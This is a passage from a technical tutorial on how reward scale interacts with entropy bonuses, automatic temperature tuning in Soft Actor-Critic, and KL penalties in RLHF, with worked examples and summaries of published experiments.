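and its solution is V = 2.51. Waiting has a soft Q-value of 0.9 × 2.51 = 2.26, while finishing is worth 1. The soft-optimal agent therefore waits with probability 0.78 at each step and takes 4.5 steps on average to finish. If the reward for finishing is 10, it finishes with probability 0.65 at each step and takes 1.5 steps on average. If the reward is 100, it finishes immediately in all but one case in 22,000.

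As the reward for finishing shrinks towards zero, the probability of finishing falls to about 0.16 rather than one half, because only total entropy remains in the objective and the agent can collect more of it by staying. Very small rewards make a policy uniform in every state only if the agent's actions don't affect how much entropy it can collect later.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this effect reward inflation and demonstrate it on a small task. An agent starts at the left end of a chain of five nodes and moves left or right. It gets a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the rightmost node, which ends the episode. An action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of 0.8 or more move the agent right, so an agent that picks actions uniformly at random moves right one time in ten. This uniform policy has an entropy of ln 2,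 or about 0.69. At α = 0.2, the entropy bonus is 0.14 per step, which raises the net reward per step from −0.05 to 0.09, so the agent does better by never reaching the end.

In nine training runs with the temperature α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress, and its value estimates kept rising as it collected the entropy bonus. When α could adjust, SAC eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more experience. Its value estimates first rose far above the true returns, then fell back as α declined.

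Yu and colleagues stress that the relative size of these numbers matters, not their absolute values. If the rewards were multiplied by 10, each step would carry a penalty of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.14, so a random agent would lose more than it gained by staying. The penalty and bonus cancel when the rewards are multiplied by about 2.8. When the chain had no end state and the agent could stay at the last node, all three versions of SAC they compared did equally well, which fits the rule that a constant offset is harmless in endless tasks.

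They found the same problem in a more natural task, in which a two-legged robot has to walk to a distant goal. The robot earns up to 300 for covering the distance and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the episode. SAC started with a temperature of 1. After about a million training steps, the robot had learned to sit in the splits without moving forward. This kept the episode going until the limit of 1,600 steps and earned an entropy bonus at every step. The bonus had decayed by about 1.2 million training steps, but at 2 million the robot still hadn't fully unlearned this behavior.

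An entropy bonus can also shorten episodes. For continuous actions, entropy depends on probability densities and is negative when the policy concentrates on a small enough range. A policy spread evenly over a tenth of the interval from −1 to 1 has an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.61. At α = 0.2, the bonus then subtracts 0.32 from the reward at each step, which penalizes longer episodes. Changing the units can have a similar effect: if the same actions are rescaled to run from −0.1 to 0.1, even a fully random policy has an entropy of −1.61.

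### Entropy in the policy loss only

Many algorithms use an entropy bonus without adding it to the value estimates. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), which updates the policy in small steps from freshly collected experience, the critic commonly estimates the ordinary return, and the entropy bonus appears only in the loss that trains the policy. Liu and colleagues show that this loss has the same form as in maximum entropy methods, which differ only in including entropy in the value function.

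Yu and colleagues call entropy in the policy loss an entropy cost and entropy in the value function an entropy reward. The cost makes the policy more random in the current state, regardless of where the actions lead, while the reward also favours actions that lead to states where the policy can be random later.

The finish-or-wait task shows how much this changes the effect of reward size. With entropy only in the policy loss, training reaches a fixed point when the action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the ordinary Q-value of the current policy. The table compares this policy with the soft-optimal one at α = 1.

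| Reward for finishing | Probability of finishing, entropy in value and policy | Average steps | Probability of finishing, entropy in policy loss only | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 1.0 | 0.99995 | 1.0 |

Both methods depend on the ratio of reward to temperature, and both need a large reward before the agent reliably finishes. But when entropy appears only in the policy loss, small rewards make the agent indifferent between finishing and waiting, and don't make it prefer to wait. (PPO implementations often divide advantages by their spread before using them, which removes most of the effect of the reward scale on the balance with entropy.)

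Yu and colleagues tested two changes to SAC. SACLite keeps entropy in the policy loss but drops it from the value function. SACZero keeps it in both but subtracts a running average of the bonus from the value targets, so the bonus averages zero. Both versions learned well with a fixed temperature on the chain with an end state, and both outperformed SAC on the walking robot. SACLite did better than SACZero on a harder version of the course with obstacles and pits.

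They then compared the three versions on many other tasks, each with nine runs and an automatically adjusted temperature. On four locomotion tasks, including the Hopper and Ant robots from the SAC experiments, the versions performed almost identically, except that SACZero beat SAC on HalfCheetah. On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control problems, SACLite was much better on three and about equal on the rest.

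The clearest gaps appeared in robot-arm tasks that never end, where reward inflation shouldn't matter. SAC did much worse than SACLite at pushing a box and at picking one up. Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the average bonus changes as the temperature falls, so the critic has to learn a moving target. The other is that the bonus differs between states and favours behaviour unrelated to the task. SACZero removes only the first problem. It matched SACLite at pushing, which suggests the moving target hurt SAC there. It did worse than SACLite at sliding a puck and at picking up the box, which suggests the bonus distracted from those tasks.

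Reward size probably played a part here. Yu and colleagues normalised the arm's rewards and clipped them to between −1 and 1, so at the starting temperature of 1, one nat of entropy counted as much as the largest possible reward. Starting at 0.1 brought SACZero closer to SACLite but did not fix SAC's poor performance at pushing. In the obstacle course, however, the lower starting temperature hurt SACLite, which needed the extra exploration.

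Liu and colleagues got the opposite result when they added entropy to PPO's value function. The modified algorithm trained more stably than PPO on a pendulum task, and it reached the full score of 864 in the Atari game Breakout, while PPO did not. They compared the algorithms on only these two tasks, with PPO's default settings on Breakout. Yu and colleagues tested many more tasks, but only with variants of SAC, so entropy in the value function may still help other algorithms. Both results are consistent with the view that the entropy reward helps when its size suits the task and harms when it competes with the task's own rewards.

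### When entropy outweighs reward

A wrong ratio of reward size to temperature can make a policy too random. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that it can also make an agent prefer the wrong course of action, even after training has converged.

Their toy example has two steps, with actions between −1 and 1. At the first step, the left half of the range leads to a good state and the right half to a bad one. In the good state, only actions between −0.1 and 0.1 succeed and earn 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that can aim precisely should go left. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft Q-values are

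left: 0.99 × ln(0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰) = −0.603

right: 0.99 × ln(2 e⁻¹) = −0.304

The good state gives 2 more reward than the bad state, but only if the agent keeps its actions within a tenth of the action range. In the bad state the agent can act uniformly at random over the whole range, which gives it ln 10, or 2.30 nats, more entropy. At α = 1 the extra entropy outweighs the extra reward, and the soft-optimal policy goes right, to the bad state, 57% of the time.

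SAC did worse than that in the experiment. Its bell-shaped policy has to stay well inside the narrow range to avoid the −20, so it has less entropy in the good state than the exact formula allows. The soft Q-values under the policies SAC learned were about −1.70 for left and −0.49 for right, and SAC's average action settled in the middle of the right half. PPO, run without an entropy bonus, learned to go left.

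Multiplying all the rewards by c makes the reward gap 2c but leaves the entropy gap at 2.30, so the soft-optimal policy favours the left once c exceeds 1.15. At c = 2 it goes left 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use the scaling identity to show that their example doesn't depend on α = 1, because multiplying the rewards by α preserves the mistake at any other temperature.

Larger rewards don't fully remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any temperature above zero, some reward for the bad state will mislead a maximum entropy agent. At α = 0.1, a reward of 0.8 in the bad state is enough, since 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.87 is more than 1 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.84. The agent then loses 0.2 in reward, compared with 2 in the original example. A higher ratio of reward to temperature limits how much reward the agent will give up for entropy, and the limit here is 2.30α.

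They also prove that, for any task and any state in it, adding extra states can make any behaviour soft-optimal in that state, even the worst possible one, while leaving the optimal policies unchanged. Each added state has one range of actions that leads back to the original task and another that leads to a new end state. Choosing the widths of these ranges and the reward at the end state can give the added state any soft value. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The reward at the end state depends on α, so rescaling the task's rewards without rescaling α to match would generally break the construction.

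To see whether something similar happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks, with five runs each. SAC was worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor with direct control of its four rotors, and controlling a four-legged robot. It was better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and making the Hopper robot hop. On the quadrotor task, SAC learned well with a simplified physics model but failed with a realistic one.

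In one state of the vehicle task, the car was about to leave the path. A second critic, trained on the same experience but without entropy, gave high values only to a small range of actions that steered the car back. SAC's own critic gave generally high values to a wide range of actions, and SAC steered further off the path. In Hopper, the same distortion led the robot to lean forward, a risky move that looked worse at that point in training but led to faster hopping later.

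They then changed SAC to use the critic without entropy in states where the two critics disagreed strongly, and called this version SAC-AdaEnt. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, and standard deviations.

| | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
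| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the strongest evidence that entropy was the cause, because selectively removing it halved the loss and made the runs much more similar. The vehicle results also suggest this, but the spreads overlap. Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle and hurt on the other two tasks, which suggests that a single temperature for the whole task may not be enough.

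The experiments don't show how much of SAC's poor performance came from the ratio of reward to temperature. The temperature was fixed at 0.2 in all six tasks, although their rewards are on very different scales. For example, getting around the wall earns 500, while the quadrotor's reward at each step is minus five times its distance from the target, minus a penalty for tilting. A lower temperature might have helped SAC on the quadrotor, or it might have made the agent explore too little.

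### The number of actions

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the bad state was attractive because the agent had more acceptable actions there. The number of actions has the same effect when the action set is finite. If all n actions in a state have the same Q-value, Q, the soft value of the state is Q + α ln n, so a state with more actions gets a larger bonus.

Suppose one door leads to a room with two actions that each give a reward of 1, and another leads to a room with 100 actions that each give 0. With a temperature of α = 1 and no discounting, the rooms have soft values of 1 + ln 2 = 1.69 and ln 100 = 4.61, so the agent picks the room with no reward 95% of the time. It prefers the first room only if the rewards are more than about 3.9 times as large.

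The number of actions also matters within a single state. If one action earns 1 and the others earn 0, the probability of the good action at α = 1 is 0.731 with two actions, 0.232 with ten and 0.027 with 100. To raise the probability back to 0.731 with 100 actions, the rewards have to be 5.6 times as large, or α has to be divided by 5.6. A reward scale that works for a task with two actions can therefore be far too small for the same task when its actions are divided more finely.

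Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) argue in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* that the strength of the entropy term should stay the same however many actions there are. Tuning the temperature for each task can achieve this only if every state has the same number of actions. Otherwise, a single temperature regularises some states more strongly than others. Their changes to the regularisation improved performance on the DeepMind Control Suite, with both fixed and automatically adjusted temperatures, and on a biological sequence design task.

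The algorithm that Hu and colleagues propose contains a partial remedy. It replaces the sum in the softened maximum with an average:

V(s) = α ln( (1/n) Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) )

Subtracting α ln n from the value of each state, where n is the number of actions available there, makes the two rooms worth exactly 1 and 0, so the agent picks the better one with probability 0.731. This turns the entropy bonus into a KL penalty for leaving a uniformly random policy. It doesn't change the optimal policy if every state has the same number of actions and the task never ends. It also doesn't help within a state. At the original reward scale, one good action among 100 still has a probability of only 0.027.

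With continuous actions, the maximum entropy depends on the number of action dimensions rather than the number of actions. SAC keeps each action dimension between −1 and 1, so the entropy can be at most ln 2 per dimension, or 2.1 nats for Hopper's three dimensions and 14.6 for the rllab humanoid's 21. At the temperatures equivalent to Haarnoja and colleagues' reward scales, a uniformly random policy would earn a bonus of 0.42 per step in Hopper and 1.46 in the humanoid, in each task's original reward units. If the humanoid had used Hopper's reward scale of 5, its bonus would have been 2.9 per step, seven times Hopper's.

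## Setting the temperature automatically from an entropy target

Haarnoja and colleagues tuned SAC's reward scales by trial and error, and anyone who changes the rewards has to repeat the search or convert the temperature. An entropy level is easier to choose in advance because entropy isn't measured in units of reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the user choose the policy's average entropy, and the algorithm adjusts the temperature to reach it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern SAC usually works this way.

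### From an entropy bonus to an entropy constraint

The method maximises ordinary return under a condition:

maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ −ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H̄ at every step t

H̄ is the target for the policy's average entropy over the states the agent visits, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where the actions hardly differ. For this reason, Haarnoja and colleagues rejected a fixed entropy for every state.

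A one-step task shows how to solve the problem. Attach a price α ≥ 0 to the entropy condition:

L(π, α) = E[r] + α (H(π) − H̄)

For a given α, the term −αH̄ is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the soft-optimal policy at temperature α. Substituting it leaves a function of α alone:

D(α) = α ln Σ exp(r(a)/α) − α H̄

Any policy that meets the condition has H(π) − H̄ ≥ 0, so its return can't exceed D(α) for any α. The minimum of D is the tightest of these upper limits. It equals the best return such a policy can achieve, because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and the policies with enough entropy form a convex set. This equality is called strong duality, and minimising D over α is the dual problem.

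With rewards of 1 and 0 and a target of 0.5 nats, D is 0.813 at α = 0.5, 0.800 at its minimum near α = 0.72, and 0.813 at α = 1. At the minimum, the policy chooses the better action with probability 0.8, so its entropy is 0.5 nats and its expected reward is 0.8, equal to D.

The slope of D at any α is the entropy of the soft-optimal policy minus the target. Gradient descent on D therefore gives a simple rule:

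α ← α − η (H(π) − H̄)

If the policy has too little entropy, α rises, and if it has too much, α falls.

For longer tasks, Haarnoja and colleagues solve the last step first and work backwards, with a separate temperature for each step. Their practical algorithm uses one temperature for all steps and alternates single gradient steps on the critics, the actor and α. The convergence guarantee requires convexity, which neural networks lack, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the alternation worked in practice. Training from human feedback sometimes adjusts its KL coefficient towards a target divergence in a similar way.

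### The same policy at every reward scale

Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies every policy's return by c and doesn't change which policies satisfy the entropy condition, so the same policy still has the highest return among them. By the scaling identity, the temperature that produces this policy is c times the old one.

In the two-action task, call the gap between the rewards g. A target of 0.5 nats requires odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the better action, so exp(g/α) = 4 and

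α = g / ln 4 = 0.72 g

A gap of 0.01 gives a temperature of 0.0072 and a gap of 1,000 gives 721. In both cases the agent takes the better action 80% of the time.

The entropy target has to be reachable. A policy over two actions has at most 0.693 nats of entropy, so with a target of 0.7 the temperature would rise forever. If the two actions are equally good, the soft-optimal policy has 0.693 nats at every temperature, so it never gets down to a target of 0.5 and the temperature falls towards zero.

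### Results against hand-tuned scales

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues compared a learned temperature with one they had tuned separately for each simulated robot, with five runs per task. The learned temperature worked well on every task with the same settings, including the humanoid tasks.

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) tested SAC with a range of reward scales on HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. SAC did well on the three standard tasks at scales between about 1 and 10, but needed a scale roughly 100 times larger on the Minitaur. They then varied the target entropy in the version of SAC that adjusts the temperature automatically, and essentially the same range of targets worked well for all four robots.

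The Minitaur's reward may explain much of the difference. On the physical robot, the reward was the distance covered per control step, in metres, minus some penalties. The robot eventually walked at 0.32 metres per second with 50 control steps per second, so it earned 0.0064 per step before penalties. If the simulated task used the same reward, measuring distance in centimetres would have supplied the missing factor of 100.

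Because the same settings worked for the Minitaur and the standard tasks, the automatic temperature probably does compensate for large differences in reward size. However, these experiments varied the reward scale only for the fixed-temperature agent. Testing the prediction directly would require multiplying one task's rewards by different constants under automatic tuning.

Automatic tuning also saved data. Finding a good fixed temperature for the simulated Minitaur meant trying several candidates, which the researchers estimated took an order of magnitude more experience than a single run. A physical robot can break during such a search. With automatic tuning, the real Minitaur learned to walk in 160,000 control steps, or about two hours.

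### The time the temperature needs

The update rule contains the policy's entropy but not the reward. If the rewards become larger, the critic first has to learn the larger values, and then the actor has to shift towards actions with higher values. The temperature α starts to rise only when the entropy drops below the target.

The temperature also moves slowly. Haarnoja and colleagues trained it with Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate at each update. Their learning rate was 0.0003. In practice they adjusted ln α, which keeps α positive, and Stable-Baselines3, a software library, does the same because it has proved more stable. A tenfold change in α then takes

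ln 10 / 0.0003 = 2.303 / 0.0003 ≈ 7,700 updates

in either direction. Adjusting α itself at the same rate would take 3,000 updates to go from 1 to 0.1 and 30,000 to go from 1 to 10, so large rewards would cause much longer delays than small ones.

The table applies this speed to the two-action task, with a target of 0.5 nats and a starting temperature of 1. The values are for a policy that adjusts immediately to changes in temperature, which real networks don't do.

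| Reward gap | Probability of the better action at the start | Final α | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 8,800 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.72 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 7.2 | 6,600 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 72 | 14,300 |

All four agents end with the same policy, but they collect different experience during training. With a gap of 10, the agent still takes the worse action only 1.7% of the time after 3,000 updates. If its early value estimates rank the actions wrongly, it will be slow to correct them. Automatic tuning therefore makes the final policy independent of reward scale, but the learning dynamics still depend on it. The dynamics would match only if the starting temperature and the networks' estimates were also scaled by c.

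Recent work on simulated robots often changes the starting temperature. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that a large initial α, combined with a high limit on the spread of the actions, sometimes made training unstable through excessive exploration. Its SAC variant starts α at 0.001 and limits the spread more tightly. Lowering α from 1 to 0.001 would take about 23,000 updates if each changed log α by 0.0003. The paper still found that automatic tuning consistently beat fixed temperatures. *FastDSAC* (2026) starts α at 0.001 on one set of humanoid tasks and at 0.01 on others, and attributes the difference to the number of action dimensions. These starting values are in reward units per nat, so they suit particular reward functions as well as particular robots.

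Some additions to automatic tuning make the final policy depend on reward size again. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a language-model training run with a constant entropy coefficient in which entropy was stable at first but fluctuated drastically after step 200. Its remedy raises the coefficient when entropy falls below a chosen band and lowers it when entropy rises above the band, but keeps it between two fixed limits. Once the rewards are large enough for the coefficient to reach its upper limit, scaling them further makes the policy less random. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) compares the agent's performance over successive periods of 100 steps and switches to a constant temperature whenever it fails to improve, and that constant also has to grow with the rewards.

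### The entropy target is also a number someone chose

The usual target for continuous actions is −1 nat per action dimension, for example −6 for HalfCheetah and −17 for Humanoid. In one dimension, a uniform policy over an interval of width w has an entropy of ln w, so a target of −1 corresponds to a width of 0.37, or 18% of the range from −1 to 1. For a Gaussian policy well inside the range, the same target corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.089.

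These percentages depend on the units of the action. If the same motor commands run from −10 to 10, a width of 0.37 covers only 1.8% of the range, and the policy is much closer to deterministic. If they run from −0.1 to 0.1, entropy can't exceed −1.61, so no policy can reach the target of −1 and the temperature rises without limit. SAC avoids this by always rescaling actions to between −1 and 1, but someone still has to decide which physical torque or angle counts as 1. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which adapts SAC to legged robots, names badly calibrated early exploration from unbounded action spaces as one cause of SAC's failures.

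A target of −1 isn't universal either. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* reports that a target of 0 worked best for walking and −0.5 per dimension for tracking whole-body motions. A uniform policy that covers half the action range has an entropy of 0. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the entropy target with a target standard deviation, which is easier to interpret but still depends on the units of the actions.

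With a finite number of actions, entropy doesn't depend on units, but it does depend on the number of actions. SAC-Discrete, a version of SAC for tasks with finitely many actions, uses 98% of the maximum entropy as its target. With two actions, the better one gets a probability of only 0.58. With ten actions, if one is best and the other nine are tied for second, the best one gets 0.20. Larger rewards don't change these figures, since the temperature grows with them.

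For training language models, *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) sets the target to a fraction of the model's entropy at the start of training, so the target adapts to the model and the task. The fraction still has to be chosen, but it doesn't depend on the reward scale.

### What the agent no longer responds to

At a fixed temperature, an agent chooses the better action more often when the difference in reward is larger. With an entropy target, it still does so within a task, because all states share one temperature. Suppose an agent spends half its time in a state where the better of two actions earns 1 more than the other, and half in a state where it earns 10 more. An average entropy target of 0.5 nats gives a temperature of α = 4.4, and the agent takes the better action 56% of the time in the first state and 91% in the second.

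If all the rewards become ten times as large, α rises to 44 and both percentages stay the same. The agent therefore distinguishes important decisions from unimportant ones within a task, but its behavior no longer depends on the overall size of the rewards.

This affects how much reward the agent gives up for randomness. In a two-action choice with gap g, a fixed temperature costs the agent g/(1 + exp(g/α)) on average, which is never more than 0.28α. With a target of 0.5 nats, the cost is always 0.2g:

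| Reward gap | Average cost at α = 1 | Average cost with a target of 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 20 |

This is a loss only if the size of the rewards means something. If a designer arbitrarily chose 100 rather than 1 as the reward for winning a game, the agent has no reason to be more careful. If the number stands for money or damage to a robot, a hundredfold increase is a reason to take fewer random actions, but an agent with an entropy target doesn't take fewer. Using the policy's mean action after training avoids most of the resulting harm, but not the harm from mistakes during training.

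The same applies to changes during training. On HalfCheetah, Haarnoja and colleagues found that the entropy of the fixed-temperature agent slowly declined as its Q-values grew, while the automatic version quickly reached its target and stayed there. With a fixed temperature, an agent therefore becomes less random as its returns rise. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives this change in Q-value scale as a reason to tune the temperature automatically. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) instead lowers the target entropy during training, so the policy becomes less random on a schedule rather than in response to rewards.

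### A minimum that acts as a target

The original problem sets a minimum entropy, H̄, but the update rule lowers α whenever entropy is above H̄, so the policy ends up near the minimum. Kobayashi (2023) argues in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* that this treats the inequality as an equality, so SAC no longer maximises entropy.

Ending up at the minimum entropy is correct for the constrained problem as stated, because the objective is return alone and extra entropy usually lowers return. Haarnoja and colleagues also expected the constraint to be tight. Kobayashi's objection is stronger if entropy is meant to make a robot robust to disturbances, since entropy above the minimum may then be worth a small loss of reward.

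Kobayashi's version adds a learned, non-negative amount Δ(s) to the entropy target H̄ in each state. When the policy's entropy is far from H̄ + Δ(s), training moves Δ to close the gap, and otherwise it gradually shrinks Δ towards zero. In simulations of three robots on two physics simulators, with 24 runs per condition, entropy stayed above the minimum H̄ on average. Returns improved on the MuJoCo versions of Hopper and Ant but fell on HalfCheetah. When random actions replaced some of the robot's own, Kobayashi's version generally did better than standard SAC.

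He also trained a real robot arm to follow a moving target by adjusting its stiffness and damping. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Test | Untrained settings | Standard SAC | SAC with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trajectory | 36.4 (14.3) | 44.2 (20.5) | 46.7 (14.8) |
| Carrying a 0.5 kg weight | 23.0 (20.6) | 12.3 (45.7) | 20.3 (29.1) |
| A person moving the arm | −18.6 (72.8) | 6.6 (71.6) | 19.5 (51.3) |

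The modified version had the higher average in all three tests, but the spreads were large. With the weight, neither trained version beat the untrained settings. Kobayashi acknowledges that the new method was sometimes worse without disturbances.

The modification may also make training depend on reward size again. The loss that shrinks Δ is proportional to α, which has reward units, while the loss that closes the entropy gap is in nats. Multiplying the rewards by 10 therefore eventually makes the first loss ten times stronger relative to the second.

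### The missing term in the Bellman equation

In the dual problem, the temperature α multiplies H(π) − H̄, but SAC's value estimates include only αH(π). *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) points out that the derivation also requires −αH̄ at every future step. For HalfCheetah, with a target of −6 and a temperature of 0.2, this term would add 1.2 to the reward at each step.

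You argues that omitting the term makes the Q-values too high or too low, which changes how sharply the policy favours the best action, so the agent explores too much when the target is positive and too little when it is negative. That argument doesn't hold for a task that never ends, because with a constant temperature the missing term is a constant offset, which leaves the softmax policy unchanged. You's experiment uses one pendulum task and one random seed, so it is weak evidence for a general effect.

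The −αH̄ term matters more when the agent can end the task. Without it, entropy bonuses can reward the agent for staying alive or for finishing early, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Including the term makes the net bonus α(H(π) − H̄), which averages zero over the visited states once the policy meets its entropy target. This closely resembles SACZero, which subtracts a running average of the bonus.

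### Entropy over a whole trajectory

*Mind Your Entropy* makes two further criticisms. First, each change in α also moves the critic's targets, as Yu and colleagues noted. Second, the temperature update depends only on the entropy at the current step, not on the randomness in the steps that follow.

The proposed algorithm, DSAC-E, has one critic for future reward and another for future entropy, neither of which contains α. The actor maximises the first plus α times the second, including the entropy of the current step. The temperature update compares the discounted total entropy with a budget

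H_budget = ρ H̄ / (1 − γ)

where ρ is a factor the user chooses. The separation also helps when reward size changes. Multiplying the rewards by 10 changes the targets of the reward critic only, and adjusting α doesn't require either critic to relearn anything unless the policy changes.

The paper compares DSAC-E with SAC and DSAC-T on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. DSAC-T is a version of SAC whose critic learns the distribution of returns. DSAC-E matched or beat both baselines on every task. The table shows the four tasks whose gains the paper highlights.

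| Task | SAC | DSAC-T | DSAC-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,336 ± 696 | 10,829 ± 243 | 12,542 ± 280 |
| Ant | 6,427 ± 805 | 7,086 ± 261 | 8,640 ± 57 |
| Walker2d | 6,201 ± 264 | 6,424 ± 147 | 7,780 ± 137 |
| Hopper | 2,483 ± 943 | 3,660 ± 533 | 3,901 ± 385 |

The trajectory constraint accounts for only part of the improvement. On Humanoid, lowering the ordinary entropy target by a factor of ρ = 20 raised DSAC-T's return by 626, separating the critics added 331, and the trajectory constraint added 756. The spread across runs was 243 to 404, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

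The factor ρ also needed tuning. The researchers set it to 20 for Humanoid and Walker2d, where they thought random actions were especially likely to make the robot fall, and to 1 for the other six tasks. On Humanoid, DSAC-E scored 11,382 with ρ = 1, 12,542 with ρ = 20 and 11,747 with ρ = 30.

With ρ = 20, the entropy budget averages −20 nats per action dimension. At that entropy, a Gaussian policy well inside the action range has a standard deviation of less than a billionth. Such a low minimum hardly restricts the policy, so the temperature can keep falling for much of training. Part of the gain on Humanoid may therefore come from letting the policy become nearly deterministic, rather than from distributing a fixed amount of randomness better.

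## Reward size against the KL penalty in training from human feedback

Reward size matters relative to the coefficient β of a KL penalty, much as it does relative to the temperature of an entropy bonus. KL penalties are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences. In RLHF, the state is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response.

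RLHF usually has three stages, which Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) lay out in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. The model first learns to imitate good answers, and the result serves as the reference policy π₀. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the response they preferred a higher score. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model so as to maximise

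E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward model's score. The reward model learned from responses like those of the reference policy, so its scores are less reliable for very different text, and the penalty discourages the policy from drifting there.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let Z be the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, and define a new policy π*:

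Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The second line, solved for the reward, gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

As in the derivation for the entropy bonus, only the last term depends on π, so π* is the best policy. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rewards and β appear only as the ratio r/β.

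Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and β = 1. The best policy answers correctly with probability

0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) = 0.232

at a KL divergence of 0.073 nats. If a correct answer earns 5, the probability is 0.943 and the divergence is 1.96 nats. A policy that always answered correctly, but otherwise kept the reference's choice among correct answers, would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so the larger reward takes the policy most of the way.

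### How the divergence grows with the rewards

For small rewards, the divergence depends on their variance. Write t = 1/β. The first derivative of ln Z with respect to t is the average reward under π*, and the second derivative is the variance of the reward under π*. The divergence is

KL(π*‖π₀) = t · (average reward) − ln Z

and its derivative with respect to t is t times the variance. While t is small, the policy has barely changed, so the variance is close to its value under the reference policy. Integrating from zero gives

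KL ≈ Var(r) / (2β²)

Doubling every reward multiplies the variance by four, which also quadruples the divergence while rewards are small. In the example, the reward has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under the reference policy when a correct answer earns 1. The table keeps β at 1 and varies the reward.

| Reward for a correct answer | Probability of a correct answer | KL in nats | KL by the rule |
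|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.00048 | 0.00045 |
| 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 1.96 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 4.5 |

Raising the ratio of the reward to the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the KL divergence by 4.2. Raising it from 1 to 2 multiplies the divergence by 5.6, because correct answers become more common and the reward's variance under the new policy rises. Raising it from 5 to 10 adds little, since the policy is already almost always correct.

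The rule is exact at every scale if the rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference policy. The average reward then rises by Var(r)/β, and eliminating β gives

gain in average reward = (standard deviation of r) × √(2 KL)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) saw something similar in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where the reward model's average score eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL. This is a loose confirmation, because most runs had no KL penalty and so the policies were not the best ones for any particular β.

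Bounded rewards also limit the KL divergence. The best policy scores at least as well as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, so the best policy's penalty, β KL, can't exceed its gain in expected reward. If all rewards lie within a range of width w, the divergence is at most w/β.

### Where a reward model's scale comes from

In the example, someone chose 1 or 5 as the reward for a correct answer. Nobody chooses a reward model's scale directly. It comes from the comparisons, through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The model assumes that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

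P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Solving for the rewards gives

r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

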